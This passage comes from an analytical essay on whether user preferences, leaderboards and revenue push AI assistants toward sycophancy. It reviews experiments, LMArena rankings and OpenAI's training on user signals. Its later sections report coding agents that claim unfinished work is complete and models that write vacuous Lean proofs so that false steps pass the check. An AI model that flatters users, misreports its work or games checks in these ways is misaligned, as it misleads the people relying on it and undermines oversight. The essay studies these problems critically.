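They also had different tasks. Meta's researchers suggest that a Chatbot Arena voter may simply pick the answer they like, while someone in a study of values may think about which answer is better. Language doesn't explain the difference, since the gap was just 0.7 points in the English part of Community Alignment. Quality might explain some of it, because Chatbot Arena usually compares two different models, and the more agreeable answer may come from the one whose answers are also better written or better informed.

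Of the three, Chatbot Arena most resembles a consumer market, because its voters are real users choosing the answers they prefer. A company that trains on ordinary users' thumbs-up ratings will therefore probably get a lean closer to Chatbot Arena's than to Community Alignment's. Meta's researchers recommend recruiting a more representative group of raters and checking that the data don't reward agreement where users need correction. Both steps can leave users' own preferences unchanged.

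The exact figures depend on the grading model. When the team graded the answers with two other models, it again found a lean toward agreement in every dataset. But the share of answers flagged as inappropriate agreement ranged from 31% to 42% across the three graders, which all judged the same set. Any two graders gave the same verdict on which answer in a pair was more agreeable, or that neither was, only 54–61% of the time.

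### Automated judges that reward agreement

Developers also use language models to rate answers during training. To see whether such judges can encourage sycophancy, Meta's researchers had Claude Opus write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The researchers' instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the criteria rewarded it. The social harmony criteria favored answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

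The team then trained a small Llama model (three billion parameters) on the criteria for each of 20 values, and separately on criteria that favored the opposite of each value. Models trained toward the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, versus 36.9% for those trained toward the opposites. The difference was largest for supportiveness, at six percentage points.

The result shows that a model can become more sycophantic because of how its developer describes kindness, without any user having preferred a flattering answer. It doesn't show how common the problem is, because the team deliberately chose values that seemed likely to produce this effect. When the team tested 20 randomly chosen values, some raised sycophancy and others lowered it. Showing models a profile of the user had a larger effect in the same study, almost seven points.

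### Advice about personal conflicts

Preference data record which answer people chose, but not how it affected them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in Science in March 2026, measured both in three experiments with 2,405 Americans.

In two of the experiments, people imagined themselves as the narrator of a dispute in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. One narrator had announced his wife's pregnancy to relatives at his brother's house, three weeks after the brother's wife had a miscarriage. Participants read an answer that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the remaining experiment, 800 people each had an eight-turn conversation with a chatbot about a real conflict from their lives.

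In the real conflicts, people whose chatbot sided with them felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologize, improve the situation or change their behavior. Yet they trusted the chatbot more, were more inclined to return to it and rated its answers about 9% higher in quality. Among the participants who wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those told they were wrong apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those told they were right.

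Warmth mattered much less than whether the answer took the person's side. One experiment gave half of the answers a friendly, personal tone and the other half a neutral one. The tone made no significant difference to how right people felt, how willing they were to repair the relationship or how likely they were to come back. A warm assistant that tells people they are wrong might therefore still lose some of them.

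Few participants seemed to notice the flattery. After the real conflicts, 7% of those with the sycophantic chatbot and 8% of those with the critical one described it, without being asked, as objective or unbiased. When Rehani and colleagues asked people to rate chatbots for sycophancy, the very sycophantic ones scored more than two standard deviations higher than the others. But those raters were reading someone else's conversation, and the questions directed their attention to flattery. People may find it harder to recognize flattery when it is about them.

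The experiment compared a sycophantic chatbot with an extremely critical one. According to the instructions printed in a preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the critical chatbot had to treat every user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", though politely. No company sells an assistant like that. The sycophantic chatbot was more realistic, because GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users' actions about as often when the researchers gave them the same conversations. The experiment therefore shows that people prefer something like today's assistants to one that always condemns their actions, but not that they prefer flattery to a fair assessment.

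The researchers didn't include a neutral chatbot, partly because people often took neutral answers as approval. They also chose ambiguous kinds of conflict for the live conversations, so the chatbot was probably right to support some participants. Participants said they would return, but the researchers didn't check whether they did.

### What "49% more often" means

The Science paper is also the source of the widely repeated figure that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This is almost certainly a difference in percentage points, though Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported it as "49 percent more likely".

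On general advice questions, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, while the counts in the preprint give an average of 87% for the 11 models. The models' rate was 48 percentage points higher, or 123% higher in relative terms. On Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the human rate was zero by definition, so there is no ratio to calculate. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of the harmful actions in a third set of prompts. The paper doesn't explain how it calculated its 49% figure, but the likeliest explanation is that it averaged 48, 51 and 47.

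These percentages also leave out answers that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action. On the advice questions, such answers made up between 57% and 86% of each model's total. When all answers are counted, humans clearly endorsed the action 12% of the time and the models between 11% and 40%. Humans clearly objected 19% of the time, but the models did so only 2–7% of the time.

Models therefore differ from human advisers largely in how rarely they object. Users may be less likely to notice a missing objection than extravagant praise. But the human answers came from popular Reddit comments and professional advice columnists, and may be blunter than a friend's advice would be.

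### Everyday economic decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann studied decisions that were less personal and found no demand for extra sycophancy. They gave 1,500 Americans ten four-step tasks each from a set of 30, such as deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how much to invest in a fund, and whether to support an economic policy.

1. Participants said which way they were leaning.
2. At random, they either went straight to the decision or first spent about three minutes with a chatbot. It was either an ordinary one or one told to help them feel confident about their leaning.
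3. They made their decision.
4. Those who had used a chatbot rated how useful and enjoyable it was, and said whether they wanted the same one for a later task. This choice took effect for 1% of participants, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly.

Both chatbots were sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one.

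Without a chatbot, people who leaned toward a higher choice ended up about one standard deviation above those who leaned toward a lower one. The ordinary chatbot reduced that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, and both groups moved by roughly the same amount. The more sycophantic chatbot reduced it by only 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected a sycophantic chatbot to widen the gap.

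Even a sycophantic assistant can apparently raise enough points people hadn't considered to outweigh its bias toward their first inclination. The more sycophantic chatbot made people more certain of their decisions than the ordinary one did, but it didn't help them more on tasks with a correct answer. People who judge advice by how sure it makes them feel could therefore prefer the worse chatbot.

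In one experiment, people did not prefer flattering answers. Half of the conversations used GPT-4o and half used the newer GPT-5.2, so readers can compare the effect of extra sycophancy with the effect of a newer model.

| Outcome | Effect of more sycophancy | Effect of GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, from 1 to 5 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment, from 1 to 5 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
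| Share wanting the same chatbot again | −1.5 percentage points | +5.3 percentage points |

The effects of sycophancy are very small, and its effect on whether people want the same chatbot again is only borderline significant. But the estimate is precise enough to rule out anything more than a trivial increase in demand. For tasks like these, a company would gain more by improving its model than by making it more flattering.

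These results don't show that people dislike sycophancy itself, because the ordinary chatbot may already have been near their preferred level of agreeableness. The tasks also gave participants little reason to want reassurance, since deciding how much to invest in a fund is less likely to affect someone's pride than a quarrel with a sister. Participants could earn money in many of the tasks, which may have made them value useful advice more. Conlon and Schwardmann expect sycophancy to have stronger effects on decisions that involve a person's identity or ego.

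### Political opinions

In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025), Rathje, Ye and colleagues tested how chatbots affect political opinions. PsyPost's *sycophantic chatbots inflate peoples perceptions that they are better than average* describes the design. In one experiment, people discussed gun control with an ordinary chatbot, one told to validate their views, or one told to question them. A control group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs. Before and after the conversation, participants rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were. A second experiment, with 1,019 people, repeated this with other political issues.

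According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the ordinary chatbots did not change people's political attitudes, but those told to validate or question them sometimes did. Sycophantic chatbots also made people more likely to think they were better than average, according to a PsyPost headline. This suggests one reason people might enjoy a validating chatbot even when it doesn't change their opinions.

### Why the experiments disagree

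Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies compared different things. The table starts with the least agreeable alternative, a chatbot that always condemned the user, and ends with the most agreeable, an ordinary chatbot that was already sycophantic.

| Study | Less agreeable option | More agreeable option | What people favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* | Always judges the user to be wrong | Sides with the user about as often as commercial models | The one that sides with them |
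| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | Neutral or challenging | Agrees with and supports the user's views | The sycophantic one, chosen by 54.6% |
| *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* | Told to put accuracy first | Ordinary, mildly sycophantic or very sycophantic | Any of the more agreeable ones, with no clear difference among them |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary, already sycophantic | Told to make users confident in their leaning | The ordinary one, very slightly |

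As the less agreeable option becomes more agreeable, the preference for the more agreeable one shrinks and then slightly reverses. All four results could fit if users prefer a level of agreeableness near that of today's commercial models and their satisfaction changes little above it. The sycophantic assistant's popularity, at 54.6%, also fits, because the neutral assistant it was compared with presented several perspectives without agreeing with any, which made it less agreeable than an ordinary chatbot.

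If this is right, user demand would keep sycophancy near its current level instead of pushing it higher. That is only partly reassuring, because current models already object to users' actions far less often than human advisers do.

The preference for agreeable answers also varies with the topic. Chatbot Arena's voters leaned toward the more agreeable answer by 7.8 points when little depended on the answer being right and by 16.3 points when a lot did. Among HH-RLHF's crowdworkers, the lean fell from 12.5 points when the stakes were low to 2.9 when they were high. High stakes thus seem to make some people want reassurance and others want a second opinion. The real users in these data, Chatbot Arena's voters, fall into the first group, which is a reason to be cautious about applying Conlon and Schwardmann's result to personal advice.

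There is weaker evidence that people want flattery most when they are discussing their own lives. In the experiments on personal conflicts, the 13% increase in people's willingness to return was about the same for imagined disputes as for real ones. The sycophantic answers had about twice as large an effect on people's sense of being right in the imagined disputes, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about their own quarrels. Participants were asked to put themselves in the narrator's place even in the imagined disputes, so a fairer test would compare advice about one's own conflict with advice about a stranger's.

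Longer use could reduce or increase demand for sycophantic AI. Some people quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* found ChatGPT's feedback meaningless once it would validate any position. Others lost motivation when they realized their confidence had rested on flattery. People are unlikely to reach such conclusions in a three-minute chat, so short experiments may overstate how much they like sycophancy. But if sycophantic AI makes talking to other people feel more effortful over time, as *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports, users may return to it more often even as they enjoy it less.

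### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would randomly assign people one of three versions of the same assistant for several months and let them ask their own questions. One version would challenge users only when their claims or plans called for it, another would be as sycophantic as current commercial models, and the third would be more sycophantic than those models. All three would have the same warm tone and abilities. The researchers would record ratings and return visits, and at the end each person would try all three versions and choose one to keep.

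If people want ever more flattery, the most sycophantic version should keep the most users, and its lead should last. If they prefer about as much agreeableness as models show today, the middle version should keep the most. If they mainly dislike unfair or cold criticism, the version that challenges them only when it should would do as well as the others, and companies could reduce sycophancy without losing many users.

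The differences may be small, so the experiment would have to be large. Suppose 60% of users are still active after three months, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two percentage points. By a standard approximation, each version would need about

16 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.02² = 9,600 users,

or 28,800 in all. That would be expensive for a university. For a company with 100 million users, it would take fewer than three in every 10,000.

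## Do usage, subscriptions and leaderboards turn that preference into market success?

Users' preference for agreeable answers affects the market only if it changes numbers that companies act on. The main ones are an assistant's number of daily users, rank on public leaderboards and revenue, which don't always rise and fall together.

### Training GPT-4o on users' choices

ChatGPT sometimes shows people two answers side by side and asks which they prefer. In the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) investigated how OpenAI used those choices. According to the fuller text of the article, which Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, ChatGPT showed such comparisons millions of times a day. OpenAI turned the results into a training signal for GPT-4o, a method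 that staff called LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

People who worked on the model told the reporters that early versions with heavy training of this kind showed little improvement on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. But one version that the company entered anonymously on the LMArena leaderboard did far better than expected. Daily use of ChatGPT also rose, an increase one of these people called a "wow" bump. OpenAI tracked GPT-4o's contribution to daily users on internal dashboards and praised it in staff meetings.

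This is good evidence that training on users' choices can raise usage, though the reporters don't say by how much. It is weaker evidence that flattery does, because people also choose answers for their clarity, layout or humor. GPT-4o could also handle sound and images, which probably attracted users regardless of its tone.

Some employees warned that relying too much on user signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using those signals in later updates because GPT-4o had been so popular. In May 2025, OpenAI described thumbs-up ratings as an additional signal in the failed April update, but according to the Journal, the company had already been training on users' preferences for at least a year.

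In early December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" shortly after Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on LMArena. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) describes an eight-week push to fend off Google. Altman told staff to pause side projects such as the Sora video generator and improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". As an example of the goal, he wrote that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena".

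The memo is the most direct public evidence for the premise that competition pushes companies toward user approval. Seven months after withdrawing a model because it flattered users, OpenAI responded to a competitor by returning to the kind of user feedback that had contributed to the flattery. But the company says it had changed its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balances this feedback with expert review. The memo shows what Altman wanted to improve, but not whether later models flattered users more.

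### What a vote is worth on LMArena

LMArena began as Chatbot Arena and now operates as Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the site, explains that it turns the votes into scores with a logistic regression. This is the same formula that developers use to turn preferences into rewards, on a different scale. If one model leads another by d points, its expected share of the votes between them is

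1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the votes, as *RSI Arena* (2026) also notes.

The formula lets us estimate roughly how much flattery helps a model. In Meta's analysis of Chatbot Arena votes, people chose an answer 55% of the time when it alone agreed inappropriately with the user, and 26% of the time when it alone wrongly challenged the user. Suppose a model is exactly as good as its rivals, except that it makes one of these mistakes in a tenth of its contests.

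| Mistake in a tenth of contests | Share of all votes | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees when it shouldn't | 50.5% | about +3 |
| Challenges the user when it shouldn't | 47.6% | about −17 |

By this estimate, flattery itself gains a developer very few votes, while contradicting users who are right loses a good deal more. The estimate is crude because the two answers usually come from different models, so some votes reflect other differences in quality.

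Tone seems to matter more. Arena used a language model to classify the tone of answers, and those it labeled very positive beat neutral ones 64% of the time. When Arena adjusted the rankings for tone, emojis and formatting, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 fell, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. Arena acknowledges that the cheerful answers may also have been better. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, so voters didn't simply want to feel good. Arena says this is likely because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

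### The Llama 4 episode and private testing

In April 2025, a special version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on LMArena. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). AINews reports that Meta described it as "optimized for conversationality", and that the public version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

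Tuning a model for voters can evidently raise its leaderboard rank by many places. Part of the gain came from presentation, since The Decoder reports that the special version fell from second to fifth under "style control", which uses regression to adjust scores for differences in length and formatting. The rest could have come from friendliness, agreement or something else. Meta released a different version to the public, so the high ranking didn't mean that people were using the model voters had liked.

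Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) accused LMArena of favoring a few large developers by letting them test many model variants privately and publish only the best score. One developer had tested 27 variants. The favored developers also received more of the site's data, which helped them tune models to its voters.

Private testing can raise a score through luck or by finding a variant that voters prefer. Suppose all 27 variants are equally good, but chance typically moves a measured score by 10 points. The best of the 27 will then score about 20 points too high on average. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that this bias vanishes quickly as new votes come in, which is true of the gain from luck. But if voters do prefer one variant, perhaps because it flatters more, new votes will confirm its lead. The Decoder quotes LMArena's reply that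 helping models "optimize for millions of people's preferences" is "a positive thing". Whether it is positive depends on how often those preferences favor answers that serve people badly.

Arena has since tightened its rules. The April 30, 2026 version, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants a model ranked before general release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Scores from private tests remain preliminary until enough new votes arrive, and Arena publishes a list of retired models. Developers may still test several variants privately and receive conversation data from those tests.

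Style control has been Arena's default view since May 2025, but it doesn't adjust for whether an answer agrees with the user, so a short, plain answer that endorses a mistake keeps any advantage it gets from agreeing. Arena's *Product Changelog* lists a July 2026 ranking that accounts for factual accuracy, which should penalize agreement with factual errors. The same month, Arena introduced automatic rankings from reward models trained on millions of its users' votes. If those votes favor agreement, the automatic rankings probably will too.

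Arena now uses more than votes to rank AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a ranking that draws on what users do, such as downloading a file or asking for another attempt. In October 2026 Arena added an "Alignment Index", which covers unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive claims to have finished a task, but not flattery.

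### From votes to market share

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) write in *Leaderboard Hacking* that these rankings influence users' choices, funding and revenue, and can still be manipulated. But voting between two unnamed models is free and doesn't commit the voter to using either one. Price, habit and what is already on their phones also affect which assistant people choose for daily use.

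*Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of habit. Ten simulated users took factual questions to competing models and gradually came to favor those that had answered them correctly. Qwen3, the most accurate of seven models, received 57.8% of the questions in the second half of the simulation if it had been available from the start, but only 36.0% if it arrived halfway through, with the same accuracy and the same rivals. A simulation with ten users is too small to measure the effect in a real market, but habit would similarly limit how much a newcomer could gain by flattering users slightly more than an established assistant does.

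### Who pays

An enormous consumer audience was not enough to make OpenAI a bigger earner than Anthropic. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, but by August Anthropic had annualized revenue of more than $65 billion, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI, according to TIME figures cited in eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026). eWeek points to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which had become a leading product among developers.

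Business customers may weaken the commercial case for flattery, because an employer that pays for software gains little from its programmers feeling praised. If the same model also serves people seeking advice, programmers' demands will influence that advice too, but those demands may have little effect on a consumer app that uses a separately tuned model.

Changes in consumer market share are hard to attribute to sycophancy. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported in April that ChatGPT was losing consumers to Google's Gemini. A Gemini model was the most sycophantic of the eight that Pulipaka and colleagues tested later that year, but it came out months after the shift. Google had also gained many users from an image generator that went viral in August 2025.

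Cancellations would be better evidence than total revenue, especially if a company gave subscribers different versions at random and compared cancellations between the groups. Total revenue can't show whether people left because an assistant flattered them too much, too little or not at all. OpenAI's decision to bring back GPT-4o for paying users in August 2025 suggests that it was worried about losing subscribers, but doesn't show how many it would have lost.

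Advertising could make engagement more valuable. A subscriber who chats for an extra hour pays the same fee but uses more computing power, so the company may lose money on that hour. If the assistant carries advertisements, the extra hour gives the company more chances to show them. To find out whether flattery increases advertising income, researchers would need data on usage and advertising income from users randomly assigned to different versions of an assistant. Companywide revenue figures don't provide this.

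### Are models becoming more sycophantic?

If demand for flattery dominated the market, newer models should flatter more than older ones. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for this trend by sending 60 standard opening messages to 54 models from eight companies. In each message, a user described an economic decision and said which way they were leaning. Another model then counted the arguments for and against that leaning in each reply.

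All 54 models gave more supporting than opposing arguments. The first few were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but the rise since 2024 is small and not statistically significant (p = 0.136). Even if the rise is real, models would take about ten years at that rate to become as sycophantic as the chatbot that Conlon and Schwardmann had instructed to make users confident.

Their participants also preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o without knowing which model they were using. GPT-5.2 was, if anything, better at moving people away from their first inclinations, though the difference wasn't always significant. Newer models can apparently win users by improving in other ways. This is consistent with the loyalty of the #keep4o campaigners, who had used GPT-4o for months, while the participants had about three minutes.

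The comparison of 54 models has two weaknesses as a test of the market. It covers only first replies, and when Pulipaka and colleagues tested longer conversations, 94% of the sycophantic failures their judge cited came after the first reply. It also counts every model equally, however many people use it. Suppose 60% of one model's arguments support the user and 70% of another's do. The average across the two models stays at 65% even if four fifths of users move to the more sycophantic one, but the average weighted by users rises to 68%. Market selection for sycophancy could therefore be happening without showing up in the trend.

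Later measurements don't show a steady rise either. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gave three generations of Gemini models average sycophancy scores of 1.43, 1.83 and 1.48. The increase in the middle generation was statistically reliable but small.

Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, found that even the direction of the trend depends on how the user asks. He asked 106 models yes-or-no questions about 20 personal choices, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Both options were reasonable, so the test measures how much the user's wishes sway a model, not whether agreement does harm. GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed 4 percentage points more often with the wording "Luna is the better choice, right?" than with "Is Luna the better choice?", while the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 28 points less often. In five of six model families, the effect of the "right?" wording shifted toward less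 agreement over time.

On that evidence, newer models look better at resisting pressure, but the result depends on how the question is worded. When the neutral question was "Should I go with Luna?", adding "right?" lowered agreement in old and new models alike, and release order no longer predicted the effect. When users wrote "I've settled on Luna" before asking, 105 of the 106 models became more likely to agree, by 24 points on average. Parikh suggests that developers may have trained models against requests that resemble "right?" questions. If so, a test that used only that wording would show sycophancy disappearing, even though users who phrased things differently still got agreement.

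Models released at about the same time also differ widely. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight late-2026 models under their usual settings and found that they gave in to users or flattered them in 26% to 64% of the sycophancy scenarios. Grok 4.6 had the lowest rate but was often cold, failing 26% of the tests of how well it acknowledged users' feelings. GPT-6 Astra had a sycophancy rate of 27% and failed under 1% of the tests on acknowledging feelings. Competition evidently hasn't made every company's models equally agreeable.

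These rates overstate how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke it. They also wrote two versions of each scenario and tried both on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models. If it failed only one version, they kept that one. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's analysis of real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. An average across all topics could therefore stay flat while sycophancy increased in the few areas where people find it hardest to resist.

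### Two explanations for a flat trend

If the trend really is flat, one explanation is that companies have already found the level of agreement that users like and would gain nothing by making models more sycophantic. The other is that users would reward more flattery, but companies hold back for fear of lawsuits, bad publicity or harm to users.

Price's equation shows why the trend alone isn't enough to distinguish a satisfied market from restraint. In a satisfied market, user selection and developers' changes might both have zero effect on the average. Under restraint, selection might add 0.02 in each round while safety training removes 0.02. The average stays the same in both cases, but if companies stopped that training, the average would rise only in the second.

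A better test is to offer users a more sycophantic version and see whether they prefer it. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants slightly preferred the ordinary chatbot, which supports the idea that users already get as much sycophancy as they want, at least for economic decisions. OpenAI's test users preferred the HH version of GPT-4o, but the company withdrew it, which looks more like restraint. Both explanations could be right for different kinds of conversation.

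Restraint can explain why models don't flatter more, but not why they still flatter as much as they do. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote a standing instruction asking for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. It cut sycophantic failures by roughly half or more in the four models they tested, without making the replies colder. For GPT-6 Astra, failures fell from 27% to 8%. The researchers had tuned the instruction to their own test, so it may work less well elsewhere. Still, companies could probably reduce sycophancy further without making replies much colder. They may not have done so because they expect users to prefer the present level, or because they have given the problem little priority.

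## Does being able to check the result reduce demand for flattery?

Gentzkow and Shapiro's model of reputation implies that users will punish an AI more for flattering them about their code than about a quarrel, because bad code soon fails when they run it, while they may never find out that they were misled about the quarrel. If so, companies that earn their money from programmers have more reason to build frank models than companies whose users mostly want advice or companionship.

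### Goods that buyers can judge before purchase, after use or never

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson separated qualities that buyers can judge before they pay, such as the style of a dress, from qualities they can judge only by using the product, such as the taste of canned tuna. Economists call the two kinds search goods and experience goods. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality buyers can't readily judge even after use. One of their examples was removing an appendix, since a patient who recovers still doesn't know whether it was diseased.

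A single answer from an assistant can have all three kinds of quality. The user can judge its tone while reading and its code after running it, but she may never be able to judge its opinion of her marriage. Because she can judge tone first, a thumbs-up she clicks while reading rewards how the answer sounds, even if the code fails a minute later. Retention and cancellations happen late enough to reflect that failure too.

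Common kinds of advice differ in how soon, how clearly and to whom the result appears.

| Advice | When the result appears | How clear it is | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Seconds, or months for a hidden bug | Clear if the program crashes, less so if it runs but does the wrong thing | The programmer, or whoever uses the program later |
| Medical | Days to years | Often unclear, since many illnesses pass or worsen anyway | The patient and the doctor |
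| Investing | Months to decades | Clear in money, unclear in its cause | The investor |
| Relationships | Often never | Very unclear, since nobody sees how the other choice would have gone | Often the other person more than the user |

Flattery loses a company goodwill only if the user checks the answer, the check exposes the mistake, and the user blames the assistant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of programmers run the check, 75% of those checks expose the mistake, and half of the programmers who see it blame the assistant. The company then gets caught in 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 30% of cases. If wrongful agreement gains the company one unit of goodwill and getting caught loses it ten, agreement benefits the company only when the chance of getting caught is below 10%, so flattering these programmers hurts it. But if only 20% of them run the check, the chance falls to 7.5% and flattery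 benefits the company even in coding.

### Tasks with a right answer

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment included objective tasks, which have a correct answer, and subjective ones. In one objective task, participants estimated a tax bill from simplified tax tables and earned a bonus if they came within $500. Before each decision, participants said whether they would rather discuss that task with a chatbot or save the conversation for a later task. They wanted the chatbot more for objective and complex tasks, and less for moral tasks and tasks whose outcome depended on other people's choices. The ordinary chatbot did help on objective tasks, reducing errors by 0.12 standard deviations.

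People therefore seem to seek out AI where it can help them find an answer, which is encouraging for the hypothesis. But the chatbot moved people away from their first inclinations by a similar amount in objective and subjective tasks, and the researchers found no significant difference for moral, strategic or complex tasks either. It also raised people's certainty about equally, by 0.14 standard deviations where there was a correct answer and 0.12 where there wasn't.

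These comparisons show whether it matters that a right answer exists, but not whether it matters that the user sees it. Participants rated each chat immediately after deciding. In the investment task, they received the value of their investment a year later, after they had said whether they wanted the same chatbot again. To test the hypothesis properly, researchers would have to tell some participants their results before asking which chatbot they preferred.

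### Novice programmers with the scores in front of them

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, came closer to such a test. They asked 24 undergraduates to repair two machine-learning programs, one that predicted income and one that predicted wine quality. Each program contained four planted errors and a built-in function that displayed its scores, so students could see whether a change had helped. Each student worked on one program with a chatbot that validated their misconceptions and on the other with a chatbot that corrected them. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and behaved alike when the student had no misconception.

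Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, a gain statistically indistinguishable from zero. Yet they rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable, and 17 of the 24 students described no difference related to sycophancy.

The students felt that they had improved the program more with the corrective chatbot, and they gave it higher marks for offering alternative ideas. But they mostly didn't blame the assistant for poor results. One student blamed a poor result on having asked uninformed questions. Another assumed that the sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternatives because nobody had asked it an open-ended question. A student who worked with the corrective chatbot rejected its correct warning that the program was fitting its training examples too closely, and rated the chatbot as unreliable because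 of it.

The scores were also harder to interpret than a crash. In the income data, low earners outnumbered high earners ten to one, so a program that labeled everyone low-income would be right about 91% of the time but find none of the high earners it was supposed to find. The researchers deliberately didn't tell students which score to improve, so a misguided change could look like a success.

The study was small, and its participants were beginners who had 10 to 15 minutes per program. Professional programmers would probably recognize bad advice sooner, and sycophancy did less damage to the beliefs of students who already used AI heavily. Still, even though the students could check the result, sycophancy barely lowered their ratings of the chatbot.

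### Coding agents that report their own success

Coding agents edit files and run commands on their own, then write a report. A user who reads only the report gives up the chance to judge the code by running it, which is what made code an experience good. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports.

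They also collected cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. Of the 339 claims they classified in these cases, 69% overstated success. One agent said it had fixed a database's setup, but when the user restarted the server, the same errors appeared because the new routine was discarding every command it was meant to run.

Users do object to this when they catch it. In the challenged cases, 40% of their messages expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18% in other sessions, and sorting out each problem took about four more messages and 13 minutes of the agent's time. The researchers chose these cases because somebody had complained, which accounts for some of the dissatisfaction, but the figure was still 31% without the first complaint. These figures don't measure cancellations, and they leave out everyone who never restarted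 the server.

Agents' mistakes in reporting their work tend to favor what users want to hear. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which agents build or improve other agents, found nine final reports that the records contradicted, and all nine claimed the work was complete. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. This looks like sycophancy about the agent's own work, but some of the false reports may be honest errors. An agent can also truthfully report that all its own tests passed and still leave the user with broken code. In *FeatureArc* (2026), which has agents add features to a program in stages, agents stopped when their own tests passed. Their code then passed the benchmark's hidden tests 53% of the time, compared with 48% when their own tests had failed.

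Agents also flatter users by carrying out requests they should have questioned. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) describes agents that keep modifying code that needs no change. Each edit may look plausible, and the usual coding benchmarks don't reward an agent for leaving good code alone.

Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, gave 14 combinations of model and coding software a set of small programming jobs. Most never reported a job as done after taking a shortcut, which is much better than the 37% in real sessions, though Parikh counted a narrower fault on shorter tasks. The combinations differed far more when the user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. In six such exchanges, Claude Code never went along without mentioning the contradiction, while OpenAI's Codex went along without mentioning it every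 time. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did the same as Codex three times in Google's software and all six times in another company's. All of these products compete for programmers, so a market with checkable results evidently doesn't make every company's product equally frank.

### Proofs that pass the check

Some AI models leave users' errors uncorrected even in mathematics, where flattery should be hardest because computers can verify proofs line by line. *FaithformBench* (2026) tests models on translating ordinary mathematical steps into Lean, a language that computers can check. When the researchers altered a step to make it false, some models produced a valid theorem that wasn't the one requested. One wrote that 330 − 10 = 330 − 10. Another added the false equation as an assumption and then derived it from that assumption. Such proofs pass the check because their logic is sound, so the user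 gets no warning that her step was wrong.

*BrokenMath* (2025) asks models to prove false statements, and its review of earlier tests concludes that leading models are prone to sycophancy in mathematics. In a similar test, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) gives no points to a model that treats the false statement as true. A model that says it can't prove the statement, but not that the statement is false, gets one point, which is less than full marks. That answer is technically correct, but a student might take it as a sign that the problem is hard and keep trying.

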